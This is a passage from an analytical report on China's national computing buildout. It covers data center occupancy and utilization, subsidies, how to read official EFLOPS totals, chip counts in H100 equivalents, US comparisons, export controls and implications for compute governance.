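Many customers already use remote data centers. China Mobile's Hohhot site has trained a model for the oil industry and supports another that grades animal feed. 廉 (2026) wrote that processing Beijing's data in Inner Mongolia had become normal and that Hohhot's scheduling platform now had links to Beijing, Wuhu and Guizhou. But 廉 also acknowledged that Hohhot still had to improve its compute utilization and scheduling between regions.

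A customer can rent machines in Hohhot without a national network, as companies elsewhere rent from distant cloud providers. The network would add something new if it routinely moved jobs between owners and regions, or combined several sites to run a single job.

So far, the evidence for combining sites comes from trials. China Unicom trained a model jointly across 300 kilometers and kept more than 95% of the performance of a single cluster, according to CAICT. China Mobile and its partners reached 98% in a trial with a 70-billion-parameter model. These results are impressive because the links between sites carry far less data than those inside them. But 300 kilometers is only enough to connect Shanghai to Wuhu, and Zhongwei is much farther away.

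### How much capacity is idle

One of the program's original aims was to fill empty western data centers, Wang Jiandong of the State Information Center told China Securities Journal (中国证券报) in 2022. Three years later, racks in Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei were only 34–41% occupied, according to a May 2025 article by the Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association, cited by Hanso. The target for the clusters was 65% by the end of 2025. The association also found that many western sites mainly stored data, a pattern analysts called "Eastern Data, Western Storage".

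Servers in the occupied racks can also sit idle. Irene and Nick relayed a report by the state-run Science and Technology Daily on an AI data center more than 20 kilometers outside a western city. Less than half of its racks were occupied, and compute utilization on the installed servers was below 30%, so the center was using less than 15% of the compute it could hold. Running it cost more than 30 million yuan a year, more than Wuxi's platform had sold in total.

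Utilization is also low nationally. Chinese AI data centers offered about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025, and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%, according to CAICT figures in *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026). The research institute of Inspur, a server maker, estimated average utilization at about 30%.

According to 科技四少's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, explained the 30% figure as the product of two factors. The chips carry about half the load they could, and they run at about 60% of their rated performance, so the figure doesn't mean that 70% of the chips are idle. Some of the performance loss is normal, since CAICT considers 40–50% of theoretical speed a good result for a training cluster.

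### Why local governments built too much

Local officials judge success by investment, racks and petaflops, while computing companies judge it by card-hours, occupancy and the cost of inference, 赛格大道 argued. An official can therefore meet every target with a data center that loses money.

Competition between provinces made this worse. Local governments offered subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks, hoping to raise GDP, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. Shaanxi, which has no hub, built 22 large data centers partly because it hoped to become one. Many builders also assumed that state companies and government agencies would buy the compute. When they didn't, developers began to cancel projects. Tom's Hardware reported that they scrapped more than 100 in the 18 months before July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

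Eastern cities have little reason to send work west if the investment and tax revenue go with it. Wang proposed in 2022 that eastern and western cities share the GDP and tax from such projects, which would address the incentive directly in a way that faster cables would not.

### Empty buildings and scarce AI chips

By 2026 several Chinese writers were arguing that the country's main problem was having the wrong kind of compute in the wrong places, rather than too much of it. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) responded to an estimate, relayed by JPMorgan, that up to 80% of China's data centers might be idle. It objected that the figure combined ordinary data centers with AI ones. It argued that the best AI clusters were short of capacity, while many new local sites had few customers, unsuitable chips or weak software.

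The evidence mostly supports this. Leading platforms use 90–95% of their compute, according to 科技四少, while domestic-chip clusters in smaller cities average 10–22%, according to 李小年's *囤卡三年* (2026). Old chips are losing value quickly. The hourly rent of an Nvidia H100, introduced in 2022, fell from over $7 in early 2024 to about $3.40. The newest training chips remained scarce, partly because of American export controls. Everlyn and colleagues blame some of the vacancies on the industry's business of renting small spaces to many customers, which developed before AI companies wanted whole campuses.

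Inner Mongolia's best sites, by contrast, have too little capacity to meet demand. In Xinhua's *世界算力竞逐，内蒙古何以崛起？* (2026), VNET's manager in Ulanqab says landlords face huge penalties for delivering a building late. Customers would be unlikely to insist on such terms if they could easily rent elsewhere.

The program is still partly to blame. Ministries chose Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei as official clusters, unlike the stray projects in small counties, and planners were supposed to match supply with demand from the start. The clusters' position may have improved since 2025, as 赛格大道 now lists Qingyang and Zhongwei among the cities attracting large technology companies.

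### Paying people to use compute

Many cities now issue compute vouchers, which pay part of a firm's bill for rented compute. Hohhot sets aside 50 million yuan a year for them, 廉 reported. That could help a lot of small firms, but it is only about a sixth of what China Mobile spent on electricity for its data center there in 2025.

Vouchers work best when price is the obstacle. They don't make CUDA programs run on Huawei chips or upgrade old chips. They may also work against the program's move west, because Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer more generous terms than poorer western areas, according to The Strategist. Many small firms don't need to rent chips because they can pay to use a finished model online, which 李小年 put at roughly a tenth of the cost.

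Since November 2025, Beijing has also covered up to half the electricity bill of data centers that use Chinese chips. The subsidy compensates operators for the lower efficiency of those chips, but it does little to help data centers that lack customers.

Zhongwei's approach is more promising. Hanso reported that the city rewards data center builders only once they have found customers and installed the equipment. This removes the incentive to put up empty buildings. Builders could still install servers that sit mostly idle, so a stricter rule would tie some of the money to metered card-hours.

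Far more money still goes to building computing capacity than to helping people use it. Bank of China and its partners plan to provide at least 300 billion yuan in finance to the computing industry between 2026 and 2030, including support for at least 100 AI data center projects, according to Guo. That averages at least 60 billion yuan a year, while a hundred cities with voucher budgets the size of Hohhot's would spend 5 billion yuan in total.

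### Has the program changed how companies use data?

Dong, Dong and Ma tested this in a July 2026 study in the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *Journal of Finance and Economics*. They compared listed companies in the hub regions with those elsewhere, before and after 2021. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra change in the hub regions is the program's effect. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. The model is:

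Data = α₀ + α₁ × Treatpost + α₂ × Controls + company effect + year effect + error

"Treatpost" is 1 for a company in a hub region from 2021 onward and 0 otherwise, so its coefficient, α₁, measures the program's effect. The sample has 24,146 yearly observations from 2014 to 2023 and leaves out companies that sell compute. The researchers scored each company's use of data by having language models analyze its annual reports against government policy documents.

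Dong, Dong and Ma estimated an increase (α₁) of 0.0101, or 12.9% of the average score. The effect was stronger for large companies and in the eastern hubs. Because a company can write about data without using it, they also tested the number of digital-technology patents companies received and again found an increase.

The patent test makes the result more convincing, but neither measure shows that a company ran anything in a western data center. The hub regions include Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, where the AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 probably affected companies most. Similar trends before 2021 can't rule out the boom as an explanation. The researchers also count the program's effect from 2021, although construction under it began in earnest only in 2022.

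The study's data end in 2023, so it can't show whether the newer AI campuses, scheduling platforms or vouchers have worked. Its evidence that companies in the hub regions became more interested in data is stronger than its evidence that western computing caused this.

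## Measuring the AI computing power and comparing it with that of the United States

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026). Before using such a total, a reader needs to know its date, its number format, what it covers and who issued it. Mistaking the format alone can inflate a total about eightfold.

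### Reading the official totals

Officials have published two series that look alike but can't be joined.

| Date | EFLOPS | What it covers | Format | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 230 | All data center computing | FP32 | Industry ministry |
| End of 2024 | 280 (90 intelligent) | All data center computing | Presumably FP32 | Industry ministry |
| Target for 2025 | Over 300 (35% intelligent) | All computing | Presumably FP32 | Industry ministry |
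| June 2025 | 788 | Intelligent only | FP16 | Industry ministry |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | Intelligent only | Almost certainly FP16 | Industry ministry, National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Intelligent only | Almost certainly FP16 | Industry ministry |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Intelligent only | FP16 | Industry ministry |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 | Intelligent only | Presumably FP16 | Industry ministry |

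The 2025 target comes from the ministry's 2023 action plan, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. China almost certainly met the target. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) put total computing capacity at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, so capacity needed to grow only 7% in 2025, after growing 22% in 2024.

The ministry then began to publicize only the figure for intelligent computing. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) reported 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, almost nine times the 90 EFLOPS of six months earlier. Most of that increase came from a change in number format, since *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) labels the 788 as FP16. Comparing the later figure of 1,590 EFLOPS with the target of 300 would wrongly suggest that China beat the target fivefold.

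A vice minister of industry announced the figure of 1,590 EFLOPS in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). The National Data Administration repeated it in its annual report, which CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) summarized. Neither account gives the number format. But 2,185 is 177% more than 788, so those two totals belong to one FP16 series, and 1,590 fits between them, as does the March figure of 1,882 from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

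The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) based its headline on a comparison of the March figure, 1,882 EFLOPS, with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The ranking uses the much more demanding FP64 format, and China has stopped submitting its best machines. In FP64, the March figure would be between 120 and 230 EFLOPS, according to the article.

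The 2030 target is less ambitious than it sounds. Ma Si (2026), in *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030*, reported it in September. Growth from the end of 2025 would have to average:

(9,800 ÷ 1,590)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.44, or 44% a year

From June 2026, capacity would need to grow by about 40% a year to meet the target. If it kept growing at 177% a year, China would reach the target around the end of 2027.

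### How CAICT makes its estimates

CAICT estimated computing power in its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025) by multiplying the number of servers shipped in each of the past six years by the average performance of that year's servers, then adding up the years. It rated ordinary servers in FP32 and converted AI servers' FP16 ratings to FP32. For supercomputers, it used published rankings and manufacturers' data. The total for 2023 was 435 EFLOPS: 140 from ordinary servers, 289 from AI servers and 5 from supercomputers.

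The ministry's total for the same year was 230. It differs from CAICT's because the ministry counted the computing power installed in data centers, while CAICT counted what manufacturers had shipped. Both figures are valid, but an article that treats them as a single series will report growth or decline that didn't happen.

CAICT's method excludes any machine more than six years old but counts newer ones that their owners have already scrapped. Shipment data also don't show whether a server is switched on. The method doesn't capture chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it probably misses smuggled ones. According to the summary accompanying a translation of CAICT's *White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index* (2021), the institute also left out personal computers and phones, as well as Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

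The method also gives little information about the move west, because CAICT assigned equipment to regions by where the market was. A server that a Beijing company bought for a data hall in Ulanqab presumably counted toward Beijing. CAICT credited eastern China with 91% of the country's computing equipment in 2023. The ministry put the east's share of intelligent computing at 55.9% in June 2026 and the west's at 32.6%, according to ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026).

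### From EFLOPS to chips

An Nvidia H100 delivers about 1 petaflop in FP16, so one EFLOPS equals roughly 1,000 H100s. China's total was therefore equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025 and 2.2 million in June 2026, and its 2030 target is equivalent to 9.8 million. The actual number of chips is higher because most chips in China are slower than an H100. For example, it takes about three of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips to match one H100.

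An independent count gives a similar answer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that Chinese companies could have obtained from each source:

| Source | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million |

The chips inside China come to 1.8 million, reasonably close to the official 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's companion estimate, which worked backward from the needs of China's AI models, matched the first estimate of 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk warned that errors in the two might have happened to cancel out. The first estimate has a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, mostly because smuggling and overseas rental are hard to observe.

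ChinaTalk's count also casts doubt on the official growth rate. Between June and December 2025, the official total rose by about 800,000 H100 equivalents, almost as much as the combined computing power of all the Chinese-made chips ChinaTalk could find, regardless of year. Some of the increase probably came from better counting, since the government had ordered its national survey of compute that spring.

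### Three comparisons with the United States

| Measure | United States | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center power capacity, 2026 | 56 GW | Over 24 GW | 2.3 to 1 |
| AI spending by the largest companies | – | – | About 8 to 1 |
| Share of the world's AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 7 to 1 |

The power figures come from Everlyn and colleagues, who noted that published estimates of China's capacity differ fifteenfold. China looks strongest when measured by power because that measure covers the whole data center industry, including ordinary servers and empty halls. In January 2026 the world's AI chips, then about 15 million H100 equivalents, needed a little over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At that rate, China's 2.2 million H100 equivalents would need about 1.5 GW. Chinese chips use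 more electricity for the same work, but even if they needed three times as much, they would account for less than a fifth of the country's 24 GW.

The spending ratio, a Goldman Sachs estimate cited by Damien Ma, compares the top American cloud companies with China's four largest. It probably overstates the gap, because Chinese technology companies also use state-funded data centers and construction is cheaper in China.

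The chip comparison matters most for AI. The shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which used customs records and included chips made in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share at a little over 5%, but it counted chips by owner and left out smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's total, which includes smuggled and rented chips, would be about an eighth of the world's. China is far behind the United States in all three estimates. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, slightly more than China's official total at the end of 2025.

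CAICT's shares for 2023 are quite different, with 43% of the world's AI compute in the United States and 33% in China. American companies have bought a very large number of chips since then, which explains part of the difference. CAICT also doesn't publish the average performance it assumed for each year's servers, so outsiders can't check whether it overrated servers sold in China.

### The 2 trillion yuan plan

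Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* reported in June 2026 that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. State companies such as China Mobile would run most of them.

In *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), Trivium China objected that officials had given the same number in January 2025, when they projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment in new data infrastructure over five years. Trivium also considered the sum small. It is roughly $60 billion a year, while the biggest American cloud companies were expected to spend $760 billion in 2026.

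Trivium is right about the size, since Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu alone are already spending faster than the plan calls for. But a projection of total investment differs from a plan that names state operators and favors domestic suppliers, and those details may be new even if the total isn't.

Larger figures for current investment require the same caution. *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026) put investment in intelligent computing at 728.8 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, but only 13.6% of the projects were operating and 71.6% were still in planning or preparation. Large contracts awarded in the first seven months totaled only 113 billion yuan.

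### Export controls and Chinese chips

American export controls largely explain why China has more data center space than good chips to fill it. After Washington restricted the A100 in October 2022, Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, and regulators later restricted those too. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, one of the weaker chips, before sales stopped in April 2025.

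In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened the policy, announcing that it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China, according to McGuire in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) described H200 shipments as stalled by regulatory uncertainty.

The United States has meanwhile tightened its rules on chips outside China. In May 2026 it extended its license requirements to Chinese-owned buyers wherever they are based, according to Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* (2026), an investor's analysis. Chinese companies could still rent chips from foreign owners. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 now requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The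 rule's effect will depend on how many licenses the United States grants.

Huawei can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

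Huawei relied partly on stockpiles in 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that China had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of American memory controls and their enforcement. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 once this memory ran out. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, since Huawei reportedly expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, although higher prices could account for some of the increase.

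Memory supply will probably decide whether China reaches its 2030 target. To go from 2,185 to 9,800 EFLOPS in four and a half years, China would have to add about 1.7 million H100 equivalents a year, even if it retires no old chips. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 chips in 2025, or about 550,000 H100 equivalents at ChinaTalk's conversion rates. China would need three times that many H100 equivalents every year from all sources combined.

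The 2 trillion yuan plan would increase the pressure on domestic suppliers. Tomás reports in *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* that at least 80% of the plan's technology, including AI chips, would have to be Chinese. Trivium described the requirement as 80% of the chips, which would be much harder to meet. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told Tomás that customers already use the telecom operators' data centers with Chinese chips less than rival data centers with Nvidia chips, because moving software off Nvidia's CUDA platform is slow. The rule would guarantee sales for Huawei, but the operators might struggle to find users.

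### What the buildout means for compute governance

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI by tracking and controlling the chips it runs on. Chips are well suited to this because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. The program gives the Chinese government several tools for doing this. Officials review the energy use of new data centers, and in the 2025 survey they required operators to report their chips. The national platform already monitors about 70% of the country's compute.

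The Chinese government can monitor far more computing power than it can schedule. Its trial platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could assign jobs to only 110 EFLOPS of capacity, CCPIT reported. That is about 7% of the national total at the end of 2025. The government could still stop a company's training run, but only by ordering the company to do so.

Overseas capacity is harder for Beijing to monitor. ChinaTalk's estimate implies that Chinese companies rent more than a third of their compute abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect the largest companies to lease nearly 4 GW of foreign data centers by 2029, twice as much as in 2026. Training can be done far from the user, so ChinaTalk seems mistaken in doubting that distant chips are much use for large training runs. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than distance.

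The US government has more power over those chips but also lacks information. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. It called for a "Know Your Customer" rule requiring cloud companies to identify their clients. The licenses required since November may provide some of the same information.

If China and the United States agreed to limit the compute used to train AI models, inspectors could start with the largest sites. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Gu and Yang, 2026) reports that China had 52 facilities with at least 10,000 AI chips in June 2026. Inspectors could manage that many visits, but they couldn't ignore smaller sites, because Chinese operators have already trained models across several sites in trials.

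A limit on each country's total compute would be much harder to verify. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The difference between the two figures is more than 80% of China's official total for that year. Satellite images, which helped Epoch AI estimate the load at VNET's campus, can't show which chips are inside. Chinese inspectors would have similar trouble in the United States, where private companies own most of the infrastructure and the government publishes no national total.

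### Electricity or chips

Those who think China can catch up cite its electricity supply and fast construction. Everlyn and colleagues found that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW data center in under a year. China's grid companies plan to invest more than $746 billion between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. According to Wu, opposition over electricity prices and local resources has halted some projects in the United States and Europe. If power shortages slowed American companies for long enough, China could compensate for weaker chips by running more of them.

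The United States has the advantage in chips, which for now matter more than electricity. ChinaTalk compared two 400 MW data centers and found that the Chinese one would cost $1.6 billion less to build. With Huawei servers, it would deliver nearly 130,000 petaflops in training, compared with almost 250,000 for the American one with Nvidia servers. Huawei also can't make enough chips to fill many data centers of this size. China already has about three times as much data center power for each unit of AI compute as the United States, so more electricity alone would do little to close the gap.

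Access to better chips would quickly change that. ChinaTalk calculated that the same Chinese data center would reach about 226,000 petaflops with H200s, roughly 90% of the American one's performance.
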